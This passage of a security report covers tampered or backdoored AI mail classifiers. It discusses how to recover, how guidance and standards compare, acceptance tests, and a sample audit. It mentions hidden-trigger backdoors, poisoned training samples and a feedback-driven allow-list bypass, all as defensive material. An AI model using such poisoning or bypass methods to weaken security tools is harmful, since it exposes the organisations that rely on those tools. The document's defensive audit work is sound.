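The firm still has to deal with everything the altered tool approved, so it should recheck all mail from the last time it can show the tool was sound until it isolated the server. Daily reference runs shorten this period. If Monday's run matched and Tuesday's didn't, the firm can usually start with Monday's mail. But if the tampering was a backdoor with a hidden trigger, a matching run doesn't show the tool was sound, and the firm should recheck all mail since the day it installed that version of the model.

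The exposure period may also extend past the reported time of containment. Aqua reported containing the March attack at about 20:38 UTC on 19 March, but it listed customers as at risk from one altered component until 05:40 the next morning.

Suppose the attacker had raised the threshold for ten days, so that the classifier caught 700 malicious messages a day instead of 950 and wrongly blocked 200 instead of 999. Rescanning the firm's roughly ten million messages from that period would take one server about 56 hours at 20 milliseconds each, so the firm should start with messages that contain links or attachments and come from new senders. The repaired classifier would flag about 2,500 malicious messages that employees had received, along with almost 8,000 harmless ones. Analysts could review those 10,500 messages much faster by grouping similar ones than by reading them one by one.

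Removing the 2,500 messages from inboxes is not enough, because some employees will already have opened them. The firm has to find out who entered a password on a fake login page, who ran an attachment and whether anyone paid an invoice. It should also reopen the alerts that its AI agent closed based on the classifier's verdicts, and review any allow-list entries added during those ten days.

Finally, the firm should tell its vendor which corrections it submitted while the filter was altered. If employees or the agent reported messages as harmless because the filter had passed them, those labels could end up in the training data for the next model.

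## Judging whether a deployment is secure

A buyer, auditor or regulator has to judge the example firm's deployment from documents, a few tests and the answers to their questions, because they can't watch the firm's checks run every day. Official guidance can help them decide what to ask, but most of it is voluntary and covers AI systems in general.

### Guidance and standards

The joint guidance that NSA led in April 2024 fits the example firm well, because it is for organisations that run AI systems built by an outside developer. It excludes organisations that are "leveraging AI systems deployed by others", so a firm that sends its mail through a vendor's cloud filter would have to raise the same points with the vendor. The guidance is not binding, and CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* only "encourages" organisations to apply it.

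The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) later published a sheet on the AI supply chain, and agencies from seven other countries joined it in revising the sheet in March 2026. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, New Zealand's copy of the revision, pairs most risks with a question for the vendor, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" It also suggests writing audit rights into contracts. The sheet is voluntary too, and it still refers readers to the April 2024 guidance.

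ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, as a European standard on 8 December 2025. It gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to endorse the standard and withdraw conflicting ones. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to meet it, and "should" marks a recommendation. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directives or regulations, but a buyer can still make the standard binding on a vendor by putting it in the contract.

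NIST has two relevant projects, both unfinished. The first adapts its Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve, to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, treats securing AI systems and using AI for defence as separate areas. An AI security tool belongs in both, but the proposed priorities differ. For example, backups of validated models and configuration files have priority 2 for securing AI systems and priority 3 for using AI for defence. NIST planned a fuller draft for 2026, but in mid-November the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave its status as "Reviewing Comments".

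The second project is a series of control overlays, which select and adapt measures from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. The outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) released in January, is the closest to the firm's classifier. Its two sample uses are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants. NIST planned to publish the first full drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. On 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed only a concept paper and the January outline. NIST states that "Organizations are not required to use the provided overlays."

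Both projects have new names, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 required US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". It helps to search for both terms when looking for the current versions.

### Where the documents are silent or disagree

The table leaves out the Cyber AI Profile, which mostly sets priorities for general outcomes.

| Subject | NSA, 2024 | NCSC-NZ, 2026 | ETSI, 2025 | NIST outline, 2026 |
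|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model files | Signatures and checksums to "confirm each artifact's origin and integrity" | "checksums, hashes and digital signatures", and a registry of approved versions | Developers "shall release cryptographic hashes"; silent on signatures | Proposes controls on provenance and authenticity, without details |
| Updates | "run a full evaluation" of each new model version; silent on how long to hold one | "Verify and test each new version"; silent on how long to hold one | New tests after "major AI system updates"; silent on how long to hold one | Proposes impact analyses and separate test environments |
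| APIs | "authentication and authorization mechanisms for API access" | No section on APIs | Developers "shall apply controls that mitigate attacks" through an API | Suggests "unique, non-shared identities" for services |
| Settings | Monitor for "any unauthorized changes" | Silent on thresholds and exclusions | Threat modelling "shall" cover new settings; a log of configuration changes is only a "should" | Proposes control of configuration changes |
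| No verdict | Silent on failing open or closed | Silent on failing open or closed | Systems "shall" withstand failure; silent on failing open or closed | Proposes fail-safe procedures, without details |

The documents differ most on which updates need testing. NSA calls for a full evaluation whenever the model version changes, but ETSI recommends new tests only after major updates and doesn't define "major". A vendor could argue that a one-line change to a tokenizer is minor, so the buyer's contract should require new tests after any change to the weights or their companion files.

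NSA advises using model scanners "to assure model validity before deployment", but NCSC-NZ later warned that malware that uses new hiding methods can still evade them. Scanner tests from 2025 and 2026 support NCSC-NZ's warning.

The joint sheet recommends checking a model's hash or signature, and also suggests pruning or further training to break up hidden malware. Either change invalidates the publisher's signature, so the firm has to verify the original model first.

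The ETSI standard requires operators to "create, test and maintain" a recovery plan, but only recommends that they "ensure that a known good state can be restored". An operator might therefore claim to meet the standard without ever having restored the tool, so an auditor should ask to see a restore.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding on manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU, and it puts many security products in stricter classes than ordinary software. The classes and dates below come from the version adopted in 2024, so an assessor should check for later amendments.

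| Class | Security products in it | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Anything not on the regulation's lists | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Software that finds, removes or quarantines malware; systems that collect and analyse security logs | The manufacturer if it fully applies recognised standards, otherwise usually an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls; intrusion detection and prevention systems | Usually an outside body |
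| Critical | Certain security hardware, such as smartcards | An outside body, or an EU certification scheme if the Commission requires one |

A product's class depends on its core function. An endpoint malware classifier clearly belongs in class I. A mail filter probably does if its main job is to quarantine malware, but its class is less clear if it mainly looks for fraud. AI gateways and guardrail models aren't on the lists, so the buyer should ask the vendor which class it has chosen and why. A filter that customers reach only as an online service may fall outside the regulation.

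Most duties start on 11 December 2027. From then on, a product must protect its data, programs and configuration "against any manipulation or modification not authorised by the user" and report corruption. That comes close to a legal duty to resist tampering. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, the manufacturer must turn them on by default and let users postpone them or opt out. It must also draw up a software bill of materials, but doesn't have to give it to customers.

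Incident reporting started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also covers products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security, must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report follows within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. Severe incidents include those that put malicious code into a product, so a poisoned update like cPGuard's in November 2026 would seem to qualify if the vendor sold the product in the EU.

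The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but the regulation sets no deadline in hours for doing so. eScan's customers had little reason to suspect anything for about a week. A buyer should therefore put a notification deadline in the contract, for example 24 hours after the vendor confirms a malicious release.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include safety components in critical infrastructure such as power and water supply, but Recital 55 excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" from that group. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but don't create rules. Still, a malware classifier is probably not high-risk merely because it runs at a power company.

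Because of the word "solely", a tool that also shuts down a pump when it detects a strange command may count as a safety component. The exclusion concerns only safety components, and the Act separately treats some systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk, so a product that scores employees as possible insider threats needs a legal opinion. The example firm's mail classifier does neither.

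### Questions for an acceptance test

An acceptance test should rely on evidence the assessor can watch or repeat, because a written policy shows what the firm intended and a certificate may describe an older version of the tool. If a test could interrupt service, the assessor should run it on a separate copy of the tool, with harmless files.

| Question | Evidence that would settle it | Answer that should worry the assessor |
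|---|---|---|
| What can change a verdict? | An inventory that matches the files and addresses the running tool uses | "Here is the vendor's diagram." |
| Does the tool refuse an altered model file? | A failed test load after someone changes one label in a copy, and the alert it caused | "We checked the file when we downloaded it." |
| Whose signature does the firm accept, and for which source? | A log showing that it rejected a validly signed test file from the wrong signer | "Any valid signature is fine." |
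| Can opening a model file run code? | The list of accepted formats, and a harmless pickle file that the loader refuses | "We scan everything first." |
| What did the last model update change? | Reference set results for both versions, and notes on each changed verdict | "Accuracy went up." |
| Can an outsider or an ordinary user manage the model server? | Failed connections from outside, and refused requests with an ordinary key | "The firewall blocks that." |
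| Who can weaken the tool alone? | Attempts to edit the threshold and allow-list from each type of account | "Only trusted people can." |
| What happens when no verdict arrives? | A log of what the tool delivered and held while its server was off | "It has never gone down." |
| Which updates can the firm delay? | A computer set one version behind, with the dates of its program, model and rules | "The vendor handles all that." |
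| Would anyone notice tampering? | The time between an unannounced change on a test copy and the first alert | "The tool's dashboard would show it." |
| Can the firm restore the tool without its update channel? | A timed restore exercise, followed by a reference set run | "We have backups." |
| Can it revoke every exposed key at once? | A drill in which the old keys stopped working before anyone created new ones | "We would replace them over a few days." |
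| When will the vendor report an incident? | A deadline in the contract, and the vendor's last notice to customers | "We would post it on our website." |

Adding up the answers would be misleading because one failure can make the other safeguards useless. For example, a firm that passes 12 of the 13 questions but lets a help-desk account change the update address has given that account control over most of the tool. The assessor should identify such failures and require the firm to fix them before it uses the tool.

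Some vendors don't let customers test their online services. The assessor can then ask to watch the vendor run the tests, or accept an independent tester's report that names the version and describes the tests. ETSI recommends independent security testers, and NSA advises hiring outside experts for audits and penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break into a system. If the vendor won't let the assessor watch and won't provide an independent report, the buyer should treat the question as failed.

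### An audit of the example firm

Under ETSI's definitions, the example firm is a System Operator and its main vendor is a Developer, so the vendor must publish hashes and the firm must keep logs. A company that adapts a model also counts as a Developer, so the firm would take on that role as well if it retrained its invoice classifier.

The auditor follows one message through the system and compares the files used to process it with the firm's inventory. The inventory has eight entries but omits the parser and an invoice classifier that the firm added later. Both omissions are easy to fix. She then asks an engineer to swap the two labels in a copy of the label file. The test server rejects the copy and sends an alert within a minute.

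The allow-list does worse. Its log shows that two people approved every manual entry, but automatic additions after five employee reports still need no approval. The auditor triggers an automatic addition with five test accounts, and the next message from the test sender skips the classifier. A patient fraudster could get the same result by sending several harmless messages before the false invoice. The approval rule covers only changes that administrators make, so nobody has broken it.

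The restore exercise succeeds but takes five hours. About 208 malicious messages would arrive in that time. Without screening, all of them would reach employees, compared with about ten on a normal day, though the firm's substitute filtering would stop many of them. The auditor asks the firm to keep an archived version ready on a second machine and to repeat the exercise.

The vendor shows her its release signatures but won't explain how it screens the training samples that customers submit. No test at the firm can rule out a backdoor from poisoned samples, so she records this as a risk the firm accepts, with the second classifier as partial protection. ETSI also requires an operator that uses a poorly documented model to "be able to justify their decision". The invoice classifier probably falls under that rule because the student who built it has left. The firm has no written justification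 for using it.

She approves the deployment on two conditions. The firm must stop the automatic additions to the allow-list before the next working day and add an incident deadline to the vendor's contract at renewal. The missing justification and the slow restore can wait a month. If the firm refused the first condition, she would reject the deployment, because anyone who persuaded five employees could switch off the filter for a sender of their choice.

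### Adoption and effect

Each measurement of how many firms follow these practices covers a single safeguard, and most concern open-source software. Mysterium VPN's count of AI endpoints without a login, PyPI's estimate of unpinned LiteLLM installations and the study of incomplete bills of materials all suggest that basic precautions are far from universal. However, none of them sampled firms that bought AI security tools.

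The joint sheet mentions a survey in which most organisations reported AI-related data leaks, but it gives neither the survey's name nor its size. A data leak is also a different problem from an altered tool.

Evidence that the practices reduce incidents is weaker still. The April 2024 guidance, the joint sheet and the ETSI standard don't compare incident rates between organisations that follow their advice and those that don't. Individual attacks provide some evidence. For example, pinning protected LiteLLM's container image from an attack in March 2026, but one attack doesn't show how much pinning lowers a typical firm's risk over a year.

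A proper comparison would need many firms, because confirmed tampering is probably rare. If $p_1$ is the yearly share of firms with an incident when they lack a safeguard and $p_2$ is the share when they have it, the number of firms needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

If a safeguard cut the share of firms that have a security incident in a given year from 2% to 1%, a study would need to follow about 2,300 firms with the safeguard and another 2,300 without it for a year. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The result could still mislead, because firms with better monitoring discover more of their incidents and may therefore appear less secure.

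Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act could eventually provide better counts of incidents. To turn those counts into rates, regulators would also need to know how many customers each product has and which safeguards those customers use.
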